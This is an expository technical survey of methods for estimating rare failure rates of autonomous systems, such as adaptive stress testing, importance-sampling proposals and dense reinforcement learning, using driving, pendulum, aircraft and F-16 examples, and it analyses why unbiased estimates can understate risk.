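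At the centres of these 32 regions, the recurrent network found 25 collisions, tree search found 21, and the older type of network, trained separately for each centre, found 29. But the recurrent network's best collision was the most likely by the study's measure, with a reward of −99, compared with −139 for the older network and −146 for tree search. When the recurrent network could try several starts within each region, it found collisions in all of them.

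### Repairing failures from a cheap simulator

Accurate driving simulators are often too slow for the many episodes that an adversary needs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first find a failure in a cheap simulator and then adapt it with the backward algorithm. Replaying the same disturbances in the accurate simulator may not cause a failure, because the car sees or moves slightly differently there. The adversary therefore learns the end of the path first:

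1. Start episodes in the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of the cheap failure path, and train the adversary from there.
2. When it finds a failure, move the starting point four steps back along the path and continue training.
3. If it finds no failure within a set amount of training, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, discard the path as an artefact of the cheap simulator.
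4. Stop when the adversary has worked its way back to the original start.

At each stage, the adversary has learned how to cause a failure from a later point, so it only has to learn a few more steps. Random variation in its actions lets it depart from the path found in the less accurate simulator when that path doesn't lead to failure in the accurate one. The early episodes are short, so rejecting candidate failures that don't occur in the accurate simulator takes little computation.

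Koren and colleagues tested this in the pedestrian-crossing scenario, with simulators that differed in four ways. The adversary either started with a new network or continued training the one from the faster simulator.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, new network | Accurate steps, reused network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
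| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filtering of sensor noise | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Much simpler perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

In the noise-filtering case, 112,000 steps in the fast simulator saved about 42,000 in the accurate one, so the method saves time overall only if a fast step takes less than about 38% as long as an accurate one. Industrial simulators easily meet this condition. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the backward algorithm found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 45,000 steps would take more than four days.

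Reusing the old network was faster whenever it worked, but in some trials it found no failure where a new network did. The method can also miss failures in the accurate simulator that have no close counterpart in the less accurate one. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want an instructive failure. They warn that the same bias could seriously distort an estimate of the total failure probability, making it too low.

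### Disturbances without a probability model

The likelihood term is hard to define when disturbances are drivers' choices, such as changing lane or braking, and when one driver's choice depends on another's. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) faced this problem in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, which used a simulated motorway where the adversary controlled the eight cars nearest the tested one. Each of the eight had five possible actions, giving about 390,000 combinations per step. They replaced the likelihood with the output of a classifier trained on human judgements of which situations looked dangerous.

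With the new reward, the search found crashes in which the tested car behaved worse beforehand. In one of two starting configurations, the median share of time steps in which the car responded improperly, as defined by a formal set of driving rules, rose from 21% to 32%. These crashes may be more instructive, but nothing in the reward makes them more likely.

A recent application to language models also leaves out likelihood. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, tested models that read a description of the traffic and choose the next driving action. The adversary could remove a type of sensor information, add noise, reorder the details, remove worked examples or switch between cautious and aggressive instructions, which gave 240 possible prompts for each traffic situation. The model answered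 each tested prompt five times, and the adversary earned a reward when a change made the answers less consistent or, in another variant, worse for driving.

The main experiments tested three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 20 traffic situations each. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that searching a quarter of the prompt versions was enough to characterise a model. When the reward was the diversity of actions, 45% of the versions in the full search produced more than two different actions among the five answers, compared with 43% to 45% in the smaller searches. A random quarter of the versions would be expected to give about 45% too, so by this measure the tree search did not concentrate on the prompts that made the models inconsistent.

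The learned trees had mixed success in predicting inconsistent answers in new situations. On a scale where 50% is chance, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 88%, depending on the model and the size of the search.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's collision-avoidance system with a recurrent adversary. The simulator combines components from different makers whose internal states may be hidden, so the adversary has to rely on its memory of earlier observations. It steers several other ships by choosing their waypoints, and the reward discourages abrupt changes of course to keep the traffic realistic. Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained adversary also works in other encounters and against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

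### One likely path and the failure probability

Adaptive stress testing outputs a path that a developer can replay and study. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all failing paths, and the most likely one may contribute very little to that sum. Suppose an episode has 20 time steps, and a car's sensor fails independently in each step with probability 0.01. The car crashes if the sensor fails in steps 10 and 11, when it has to brake, or in any three steps.

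The most likely failure path has sensor failures in steps 10 and 11 and nowhere else. Its probability is

$$0.01^2\times 0.99^{18}\approx 8.3\times10^{-5}.$$

Each path with exactly three sensor failures is 99 times less likely than the most likely path, but there are 1,140 of them. Three or more sensor failures have a total probability of about 0.00100, so the car crashes with probability 0.00109. The most likely path accounts for less than 8% of the crash probability. A developer who fixed only the problem in steps 10 and 11 would reduce the crash rate from about one in 920 to one in 1,000.

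Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure sets a limit on the likelihood of every other failure. But the total probability of failure is the sum over all failing paths, which can be much larger than the probability of any one path. Multiplying 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ by the number of failing paths, about a million in this example, gives an upper limit of 87, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With continuous disturbances, this method gives no limit at all, because ρ is a density and any single path has probability zero. The limit also depends on the adversary having found the most likely failure, and reinforcement learning can get stuck on a less likely one.

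Unlike the predictor-based method, adaptive stress testing usually trains its adversary on the system being tested, so an outside tester doesn't need training records. An adversary can, though, reuse what it learned from earlier versions of the system. Because the method doesn't estimate a failure rate, it doesn't need importance weights. The tester needs a simulator in which the adversary controls all the randomness, and a probability model to define which failure is most likely.

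Weighting an adversary's failures afterwards would not usually give a good estimate of the failure rate, because an adversary that has learned its task well keeps returning to one path and rarely tries the others. In the example, it would repeatedly cause the crash in steps 10 and 11, while more than nine tenths of ordinary crashes happen in other ways. Estimating the rate requires an adversary that spreads its choices over all the ways crashes happen.

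## Sampling disturbances at every step of an episode

In theory, an adversary can estimate the failure rate p with no error by sampling all the ways a system fails with the right probabilities. Let V(s) be the chance of failure from state s if all later disturbances follow their ordinary probabilities ρ. The ideal adversary draws each disturbance z with probability ρ(z | s)V(s′)/V(s), where s′ is the next state. Every episode then ends in a failure with an importance weight of exactly p. V is unknown for the systems that need testing, so practical methods learn an approximation to this distribution.

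### The zero-variance proposal

Suppose the disturbances are the only randomness, so that state s and disturbance z together determine the next state s′. The state must include everything that affects later chances of failure, such as the time elapsed. V(s) is then the average of V(s′) over ordinary disturbances, so the probabilities

$$q^*(z\mid s)=\rho(z\mid s)\,\frac{V(s')}{V(s)}$$

add up to 1. A disturbance that would rule out failure has V(s′) = 0 and the adversary never chooses it, so no episode can end safely.

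An episode's weight is the product of the ratios ρ/q\*, one for each step. Each ratio equals V(sₜ)/V(sₜ₊₁), and in the product every V except the first and last cancels:

$$W=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\rho(z_t\mid s_t)}{q^*(z_t\mid s_t)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{V(s_t)}{V(s_{t+1})}$$

$$=\frac{V(s_0)}{V(s_T)}=\frac{p}{1}=p.$$

The chance of failure from a fixed start s₀ is p, and V is 1 in a failure state, so every weight equals p and the variance is zero. (If the start also varies, the tester draws it with probability P(s₀)V(s₀)/p, and the weight is again p.) Each failing path occurs with its ordinary probability divided by p, so failures appear in the same proportions as in ordinary operation.

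In the earlier example, a car crashes if its sensor fails in both steps 10 and 11 or in any three of 20 steps. The ideal adversary raises the probability of a sensor failure in step 1 from 1% to 14%. If the car reaches step 10 without a failure, the probability for that step is 54%, and if the sensor then fails, the probability for step 11 is 75%. If the car reaches step 20 with two failures and no crash, the adversary makes the sensor fail with certainty. Every episode ends in a crash and has weight 0.00109, so a single episode gives the exact crash probability.

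However, to calculate the 14%, the tester has to divide by V(s₀), the crash probability the tester is trying to estimate. A tester who already knew V would not need to run any episodes. For small systems, a program can compute V backwards from the last step, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows.

An approximation to V is still useful. Its errors make the weights unequal but don't bias the estimate, as long as every failing path remains possible. If the simulator also adds noise that the tester can't set, even the true V doesn't make the weights equal, and the best proposal again involves square roots.

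### Learning from failing episodes

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways to learn such a proposal. Both minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution over whole episodes to the learned distribution, q. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and, apart from a constant, is the average of −log q over failing episodes.

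The first variant estimates its gradient from N complete episodes drawn from the current proposal, a network with parameters θ:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_iW_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(z_{t,i}\mid s_{t,i}).$$

Here cᵢ is 1 if episode i failed, and Wᵢ is the episode's weight. Each update makes the disturbances in failing episodes more probable, especially when an episode has a large weight because the current proposal produces it too rarely. The update has the same form as the policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning, with cᵢWᵢ in place of reward. Since early batches contain almost no failures, the program at first counts the worst episodes, a fixed share of each batch, as failures. It makes this criterion stricter as the proposal improves. Like the cross-entropy method, this works only if the tester can score how close an episode came to failing.

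The second variant learns Q(s, z), the chance of failure after disturbance z in state s. At the last step, the training target is the outcome, 0 or 1. At earlier steps, it is the average of Q over ordinary disturbances in the next state. Every step provides a training example, and the program can reuse old episodes. If there are only a few possible disturbances, the program computes the proposal directly from ρ·Q. For continuous disturbances, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to ρ·Q.

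A single bell-shaped proposal may cover only one kind of failure, so Corso and colleagues also trained two or four proposals at once. Each proposal generates a fixed share of the episodes. The denominator of each episode's weight is the average density of all the proposals, regardless of which one generated the episode. In each update, the program assigns every episode to the proposal most likely to produce it, then trains each proposal only on the episodes assigned to it.

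They tested both variants on a simulated pendulum that a rule-based controller tries to keep upright for 20 steps against random torques. The pendulum fell, to the left or the right, about once in 40,000 episodes with five possible torques and once in 51,000 with continuous ones. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true rate, over ten trials of 50,000 episodes each. Where a cell has three values, they are for one, two and four proposals.

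| Method | Five possible torques | Continuous torques |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy method, ignoring the state | 51%, 62%, 52% | 52%, 25%, 34% |
| Policy-gradient variant | 22%, 18%, 11% | 51%, 10%, 14% |
| Value-based variant | 43%, 35%, 37% | 56%, 30%, 34% |

With one continuous proposal, the policy-gradient variant usually found falls in only one direction. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, but their standard deviation over the ten trials was only 2% of the true rate, so repeating the evaluation would not have revealed the error. Adding a second proposal fixed this because it specialised in the other direction. The value-based proposals did not specialise, and Corso and colleagues suspect that sharing a store of old episodes pushed each one towards covering both directions.

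The best results are close to the limit of what this experiment could measure. The true rates came from five million random episodes, which would contain only about 100 to 130 falls, so the rates themselves are uncertain by 9% or 10%. Corso and colleagues report that both variants failed when first tried with high-dimensional disturbances.

### Fitting a relaxed failure distribution

While the proposal is still poor, a few episodes with huge weights can dominate the gradient above. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer avoid this weighted gradient in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They keep a set of N episodes that gradually comes to resemble ordinary failures, and fit the proposal to these episodes with equal weights.

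If the set could contain only failures, the program would have almost nothing to start from. Delecki and colleagues therefore replace the failure indicator with a smooth curve. If f(τ) scores how dangerous episode τ was and γ is the failure threshold, the relaxed target is

$$\tilde p(\tau)\;\propto\;\frac{p(\tau)}{1+e^{-(f(\tau)-\gamma)/\beta}},$$

where p(τ) is the episode's ordinary probability and β = 0.01. A clear failure keeps its full probability. An episode that misses the threshold by 0.05 keeps 0.7% of it, and one that misses by 0.1 keeps 0.005%, so the program can still tell a near miss from an uneventful episode. Each round has four steps:

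1. Draw N new episodes from the current proposal and record their outcomes and ordinary importance weights.
2. Compute the ratio of relaxed target to proposal, p̃/q, for each new episode and for the stored episode it may replace.
3. Replace the stored episode with probability equal to the new ratio divided by the old one, or with certainty if the new ratio is larger. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to draw approximately from a distribution known only up to a constant.
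4. Adjust the proposal to make the disturbances in the stored episodes more probable.

The final estimate uses the real failure threshold and the weights from step 1, so the relaxation affects only where the program searches.

The researchers used this method on the pendulum and three longer problems: a car at a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and an F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground. The F-16 problem has 200 steps with six sensor errors each, or 1,200 random numbers per episode. Failure rates ranged from 2 to 7 in 100,000, and the researchers again ran ten trials of 50,000 episodes for each method. The last column gives the number of random episodes needed to match the new method's average error, assuming errors follow a normal distribution.

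| System | Random testing | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | New method | Equivalent random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 steps | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% | 9.0 million |
| Crossing, 100 steps | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% | 1.3 million |
| Aircraft, 40 steps | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% | 0.9 million |
| F-16, 200 steps | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% | 1.2 million |

By this calculation, the method reduced testing by a factor of 18 to 180. The humanoid's 34-fold reduction is in the same range, but it excludes the predictor's training episodes, whereas the 50,000 episodes here include all those used to learn the proposal. In the F-16 problem, the program learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

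The comparison with the policy-gradient method may be too favourable on the pendulum. That method's error was 47%, close to the 51% that Corso and colleagues measured with one proposal, but their version with two proposals had an error of only 10%. On the aircraft problem, the policy-gradient estimates averaged less than a tenth of the true rate, though the published results don't show whether extra proposals would have helped there too.

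### Why long episodes are hard

A learned proposal q differs a little from the ideal q\* at each step, and these errors multiply. For a failing episode, the product of the ratios ρ/q\* is p, so the weight under q is

$$W=p\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{q^*(z_t\mid s_t)}{q(z_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose that the logarithm of each ratio q\*/q varies independently with standard deviation σ. A value of 0.1 means that q typically makes a disturbance about 10% too likely or too unlikely. The variances of the logarithms add up to Tσ². If every episode fails and the total is roughly normal, the effective sample size as a share of the episodes is

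$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}_q[W])^2}{\mathbb{E}_q[W^2]}=e^{-T\sigma^2}.$$

| Typical error per step, σ | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 13% | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.03% | practically zero |

50,000 episodes of 200 steps are equivalent to about 6,800 equally weighted failures when σ = 0.1, but only 17 when σ = 0.2. To keep the same effective share in episodes a hundred times as long, a tester needs errors a tenth as large at every step. Persistent errors are worse than independent ones. If q underestimates the probability of one kind of failure throughout an episode, all the ratios are off in the same direction and the variance grows with T² instead of T.

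The F-16 result is consistent with this. Its average error of 9% is about what 80 equally weighted failures would give, so the 50,000 episodes had an effective share of 0.16%. With 200 independent steps, that share corresponds to a σ of about 0.18, or less if many episodes ended safely, as they must have early in the search.

Mixing in ordinary disturbances at each step does little to limit an episode's weight. If the tester draws from ρ half the time, no single ratio ρ/q can exceed 2, but the product over 200 steps can still reach 2²⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰. A tester could instead run some whole episodes under ordinary conditions and use the average density of the two distributions in the weights. This limits the whole product, but it did not improve the pendulum estimates. Corso and colleagues suggest that the ordinary episodes contributed nothing because they never failed.

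### Smoothing the weights

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) encountered the problem in a 100-step braking test. A car with an obstacle detector trained on real traffic photographs follows another at 70 kilometres per hour and must stop when the one in front brakes. The researchers fitted a small network to the detector's record on real images instead of feeding it artificial ones. The network predicts the chance of detection from 14 numbers, such as distance and how much of the vehicle is hidden. The disturbance at each step is whether the detector misses the car ahead.

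A crash requires the detector to miss many times in a row. A crude proposal made it miss with probability 50% at every step, whatever the distance. Of 100 simulations, 77 ended in a crash, but the estimated crash probability was about 10⁻⁴⁸, because the crashes included so many unnecessary misses that their weights were tiny. The learned proposal kept the detection probability close to normal at safe distances and lowered it as the cars came close. It produced fewer crashes, 52 in 100, but its estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 10³³ times higher.

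While the proposal is still learning, the failing episodes with the largest weights can make all the others irrelevant, and learning stalls. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore raise each weight to the power 0.1 when they fit the proposal. Two failures whose weights differ by a factor of 22,000 then differ by a factor of only 2.7 in the fit. This smoothing also slows correction, because each round adjusts only weakly for episode types that the current proposal greatly over- or undersamples. The final estimate uses the full weights, so smoothing doesn't bias the estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise either. Even averaged over ten repetitions, the estimate had a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, three quarters of the estimate itself.

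Random testing could not check a probability this small. The model also assumes that misses in successive images are independent given the 14 numbers. A real detector that misses a car in one image may well miss it in the next for the same reason, such as glare, and the true crash probability could then be many orders of magnitude larger.

### Changing traffic only at critical moments

Another remedy is to leave most disturbances alone. A disturbance drawn from its ordinary distribution has a ratio of exactly 1, so it adds nothing to the variation of the weights. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this idea to simulated motorway traffic. Once per second, each car around the tested one changes lane or chooses one of 31 accelerations, with probabilities taken from recorded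 driving in Michigan. The test intervenes as follows:

1. For each possible move of each surrounding car, multiply its ordinary probability by its challenge, the estimated chance that the tested car will crash if the other car makes that move.
2. Add up these products for each car. If the largest sum exceeds a threshold, that car becomes the adversary for this step.
3. With probability ε, draw the adversary's move from its ordinary distribution. Otherwise, draw it in proportion to the products from step 1.
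4. Draw all other cars' moves from their ordinary distributions.

The products in step 1 are estimates of ρ(z | s)·V(s′), so the adversary approximates the zero-variance proposal, but for one car at a time and only when it matters. In each mile, the eight nearest cars made about 350 to 380 moves, and the test altered the distribution for five to seven of them. A single test covers 400 metres, so on average its weight is the product of one or two ratios that can differ from 1. With ε = 0.5, each of these ratios is at most 2.

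The tester usually doesn't know how the tested car will react, so Feng and colleagues estimate the challenge with surrogate models, which are two standard formulas for following a car and changing lanes. These formulas serve the same purpose as the weaker agents did for the humanoid. If they predict the tested car's reactions inaccurately, the test becomes less efficient but stays unbiased.

The researchers measured the reduction in tests by counting how many were needed for the confidence interval to extend no more than 30% of the estimate to either side. At the 90% confidence level they used, random testing needs about 30 crashes to reach this precision. A rule-based car needed 87,400 guided tests instead of 43.9 million random ones, or about 500 times fewer. A car trained with reinforcement learning needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, or about 6,000 times fewer. The surrogates should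 describe the rule-based car better, since it used the same two formulas as they did, yet the reduction was larger for the car trained with reinforcement learning.

The exact factor is unreliable. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test of the second car ten times for each of three values of ε, the average number of tests was between 2,270 and 9,400, compared with 23,200 in the single run. The second car crashed in 4.6% of guided tests, so 23,200 tests would have included over 1,000 crashes, which together gave about the same precision as 30 crashes in random testing. With weights this unequal, when the estimate appears precise enough depends heavily on when the largest weights occur. Still, the weighted rates of five types of collision agreed with random testing to within the stated precision.

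### Learning when to intervene

The 2021 method has a hand-designed rule for mixing ordinary and dangerous moves. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to choose the sampling probabilities. They collected training episodes with a fixed proposal b and gave the network the reward

$$r=-\,c\,\frac{P}{q}\cdot\frac{P}{b},$$

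where q is the network's own proposal and c is 1 for a crash. Averaged over episodes drawn from b, this reward is −∫cP²/q, which is minus the second moment of the estimate under q. A network that maximises its reward therefore minimises the variance.

The reward is zero unless the episode ends in a crash, so nearly all the training data would carry no information. Dense reinforcement learning removes the states where no crash is close and joins the remaining ones, so the final reward passes directly from each critical state to the previous one. In the main experiment, this removed 96% of the episodes and 99.8% of all time steps. The dense version also learned on a simpler task, causing as many crashes as possible, where ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

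The fixed proposal b was important because when the researchers instead collected data with the network's own changing proposal, training crashes became more frequent but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They prove that the best proposal for collecting data is nearly inversely proportional to the one being trained. Training data should therefore include many of the episodes that the current proposal rarely samples, since crashes in those episodes have the largest weights.

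| Test | Random tests | Guided tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

The criterion was again an interval of 30% to either side of the estimate. The test in the first row took about as many guided tests as the rule-based car needed in 2021, but the saving was four times as large. This suggests that much of the larger saving comes from crashes being rarer, which means random testing requires more tests, although the two studies simulated traffic differently. The 25-kilometre result is more impressive, because weights can multiply many more times on a full-length trip.

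For the first row, Feng and colleagues compared the guided estimate with one from 234 million random episodes. At the measured rate of 1.58 crashes per ten million episodes, these would contain only about 37 crashes, so the estimate from random episodes has a standard error of 16%. The comparison is precise enough to detect an error of a factor of two in the guided estimate, but not an error of a fifth.

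On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that its computer treated as real. Nobody could run 25 million such tests, so the figures for random testing must have been calculated from the crash rate that the guided test estimated. If the guided test missed a kind of crash, the true rate would be higher and the real saving in tests smaller. An interval this narrow after 156 tests also implies that at least one test in six had a virtual crash, compared with one in 300 in the first row. The published comparison doesn't explain why crashes were so much more common in the track tests.

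Later work uses the same idea for other purposes. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to the crash-value function, which estimates the chance of a crash after each move, and uses it for tests that adapt to the tested vehicle. A 2026 paper by Feng's group uses dense learning to train a safer driver, according to He and colleagues, whose four-legged robot met guided terrain only where the risk score passed a cutoff of 0.3.

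All the driving estimates also depend on the model of ordinary traffic. The 2021 model was built from 186 million data points, but these included only 14,000 lane changes, and few of those can have been the abrupt kind that causes crashes. The researchers checked that simulated speeds and gaps between cars matched the recorded ones, but this is little evidence that the model gets the probabilities of such rare moves right. If the model doubles the probability of each of two unusual moves, it quadruples the probability of a crash that requires both. Importance weights can't correct this error because they are calculated on the assumption that the model's probabilities are correct.

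## Why an unbiased estimate can come out too low

A guided test will usually report too low a failure rate if its predictor badly underrates one kind of failure, even with a perfect model of ordinary conditions. As in the earlier example of falls from steady poses, the estimate is right on average only because a few tests report far too high a rate. The figures testers normally use to judge accuracy look best in the tests that report too low a rate.

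### An underrated region

Suppose an agent can fail only from starts in two regions. Region A holds 1% of starts, and the agent fails from them with probability 0.01. Region B holds 0.1% of starts, and the agent fails from them with probability 0.1. Each region contributes 0.0001 to the failure rate p, so p is 0.0002, or one failure in 5,000 episodes.

The predictor is right about region A. It gives region B the same rating as the harmless starts, one in a million. If the tester follows the square-root rule, the normalising constant is

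$$\mathbb{E}[\sqrt f] = 0.01\times 0.1 + 0.99\times 0.001 = 0.00199.$$

Region A then gets about half the runs, each with a weight of 0.0199. Region B gets 0.05% of the runs, half its ordinary share, each with a weight of 1.99.

In 1,000 guided runs, the tester can expect about five failures from region A and 0.05 from region B. The chance of seeing none from region B is e^(−0.05), or 95%, and these tests report about 0.0001, half the true rate. Nearly all the others include exactly one failure from region B. That one failure adds 1.99/1,000 to the estimate and lifts it to about 0.0021, ten times the true rate. The average over all tests is

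$$0.0001 + 0.05025\times 0.00199 = 0.0002,$$

which is exactly p.

A longer test helps, but slowly. A failure from region B turns up on average once in 19,900 guided runs, compared with once in 10,000 random runs, so the guidance nearly doubles the average number of runs needed to see one. The tester would need about 60,000 guided runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Why the usual checks give no warning

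In a test with no failure from region B, all the observed failures have the same weight, and the tester calculates a standard error of about 0.000045 from them. The estimate's real standard error over many repetitions of the test is 0.00045, ten times as large. The false confidence is worse with 10,000 runs. About 60% of tests of this size still contain no failure from region B, and they give an estimate of 0.0001 with a standard error of 0.000014, which puts the true rate seven standard errors above the estimate.

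The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either. The common version, which ignores outcomes, is about 510 for 1,000 runs. It stays the same whether or not region B has produced a failure, because starts in region B have the same weight as harmless starts. The second version, which counts only failing episodes, is about 5 and drops to 1.1 if one of the failures came from region B. It therefore warns of the problem only after the tester has found a failure in region B, when the estimate is too high rather than too low.

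Repeating the whole test does not reliably reveal an underestimate. Ten tests of 1,000 runs have a 60% chance of all missing region B, in which case their results would agree well with each other.

Statisticians have long known about this weakness. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the variance is usually harder to estimate than the quantity of interest. Chatterjee and Diaconis call the observed variance inherently unreliable for judging whether an estimate has converged. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use the effective sample size to tune their proposal but warn against treating it as a guarantee, since it can stay high however badly the proposal undersamples failures that haven't occurred yet. In their small example, the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches of samples missed the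 other side completely, so the measured mismatch was far smaller than the real one.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that an unbiased estimate can come out too low even in a simple setting. A number X follows the standard normal distribution, and a failure occurs if X is above γ or below −kγ. The tester knows only about the upper failure region and draws samples from a normal distribution centred on γ. Unless the number of samples is enormous, the estimate settles at the probability of the upper region alone, while the observed relative error stays small.

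With γ = 4 and k = 0.9, for example, the true failure probability is 0.00019, but the upper region accounts for only 0.00003 of it. A test of 1,000 draws would typically give 0.00003, with an estimated relative error of about 7%, because the proposal produces a failure in the lower region only about once in 70 trillion draws. Arief and colleagues warn that a tester who knows little about the system's structure can also get an underestimate from the cross-entropy method or subset simulation without noticing.

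The low estimate is still meaningful. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse tests that are too short for their proposal. In the cases they study, such a test either produces no failures or measures the probability of a smaller event contained in the real one. In the example with two regions, a test of 1,000 runs usually gives a fair estimate of how often the agent fails from region A.

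Choi and Glynn, and independently Chatterjee and Diaconis, derived how many samples a test needs. The number is roughly the exponential of the average of log(w/p) over the failures that ordinary operation would produce. For the two regions this comes to about 1,000 runs. But the formula is reliable only when the values of w/p are close together, and here they are about 100 for failures from region A and about 10,000 for failures from region B. A tester also has to calculate the number from the failures observed so far. If those all come from region A and the estimate is 0.0001, the formula gives about 200 runs, so a test of 1,000 runs would seem five times as long as necessary.

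### When the true variance misleads

Even the true variance can be a poor guide to the likely error of a single test, as the earlier comparison of exponents showed. The normal example gives a more extreme case if k is 1.5 instead of 0.9. The lower failure region then has a probability of about one in a billion and adds almost nothing to the total failure probability. A typical test of 1,000 draws is accurate to about 7%, yet the exact standard error of its estimate is 14, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The standard error is so large because a draw from the lower region, though almost impossible, would have an enormous weight.

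Choi and Glynn describe a similar case, in which random testing has the lower variance but the guided estimate often works better in practice. They conclude that the better method can depend on how many samples the tester can collect and how accurate the estimate must be.

In the example with two regions, guided and random testing have nearly the same variance. With 1,000 runs, about 70% of guided estimates are within a factor of 3 of p, but no random estimate is, because the random estimate is zero if no run fails and at least 0.001, five times p, if any run does.

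The same effect complicates comparisons between testing methods. Researchers often average the squared relative error over repeated tests. Yang and colleagues note that this squared error is at most 1 for an estimate that is too low, but 81 for an estimate ten times the true value and 9,801 for one a hundred times the true value. With 1,000 guided runs in the example, the long-run average is about 5, but a researcher who saw no failure from region B would calculate about 0.3. Yang and colleagues instead count how many powers of ten separate each estimate from the true value, and report the 95th percentile across tests. This measure is more stable, and a reported rate of zero counts as an infinite error. Computing it still requires the true rate, which an ordinary tester doesn't have.

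### How Uesato and colleagues answer the objection

Uesato and colleagues considered that a predictor might underestimate the risk of some starts, and answered in part that a predictor trained on weaker agents typically overestimates risk. Overestimating every risk by the same factor doesn't help, because the factor cancels from the proposal. If the predictor in the example multiplied every risk by ten, 95% of tests would still miss region B.

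Adding a fixed amount to every prediction helps a little more. Suppose the weaker agents sometimes failed from every kind of start, so the predictor adds 0.001 to each predicted risk. Region B's share of the runs rises from 0.05% to just under 0.1%, about the same as in random testing. But region A's share falls from 50% to about 3%, which removes most of the benefit of guided testing. For region B to get more runs than in random testing, the predictor must assign it a higher risk than the average start, which requires information specific to region B.

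The humanoid predictor could supply this information because it gives high risk scores, up to one half, to poses unlike any in its records. If region B were the only unfamiliar region and had a score of one half, it would get 26% of the runs, close to the 24% that a perfect predictor would give it. The tester would then see about 26 failures from region B in 1,000 runs, which would solve the problem.

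The protection weakens as more starts become unfamiliar. If another 9.9% of starts were equally unfamiliar but harmless, region B would get about 1% of the runs and region A only 1.4%. Guided testing would then reduce the variance by a factor of 2.4. The protection fails completely if the network represents the starts in region B as similar to known safe ones, as the example assumes.

The example is also a counterexample to the paper's argument that large weights would have revealed any badly undersampled kind of failure in the measured error curves. Region B gets nearly 500 times fewer runs than it would with a perfect predictor, yet with 10,000 guided runs, about 98% of estimates would lie within a factor of 3 of p. Random testing needs about 24,000 runs to reach 95%, so guided testing would look more than twice as efficient by this measure, even though six in ten of the guided tests contain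 no failure from region B. The error curve would reveal the undersampling if region B caused more than two thirds of all failures, because the typical estimate would then be below p/3.

Their broadest answer is that random testing has little chance of revealing any failures in a practical number of runs, so almost any guided test is an improvement. The example supports this, since a tester has an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 random runs. A guided estimate of half the true rate is much more useful than seeing no failures, provided the tester presents it as the rate of the failures found so far, not of all failures.

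### Defensive mixtures

A defensive mixture limits the harm that an underrated region can do. The tester draws a share α of the starts from a guided distribution s and the rest from P:

$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,P(x).$$

Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α)P(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half of the runs are random, the limit is 2. For the same reason, finding a particular kind of failure never takes more than 1/(1 − α) times as long as it would with random testing.

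The table applies several proposals to the example. Its last column shows how much a single failure from region B would add to the estimate in a test of 1,000 runs.

| Proposal | Share of runs in region B | Runs per failure from B | Chance of none in 1,000 runs | Added by one such failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.1% | 10,000 | 90% | 5 times p |
| Square-root rule | 0.05% | 19,900 | 95% | 10 times p |
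| Half random, half square-root rule | 0.075% | 13,300 | 93% | 7 times p |
| Proportional rule | 0.001% | 1 million | 99.9% | 500 times p |
| Half random, half proportional rule | 0.05% | 19,800 | 95% | 10 times p |
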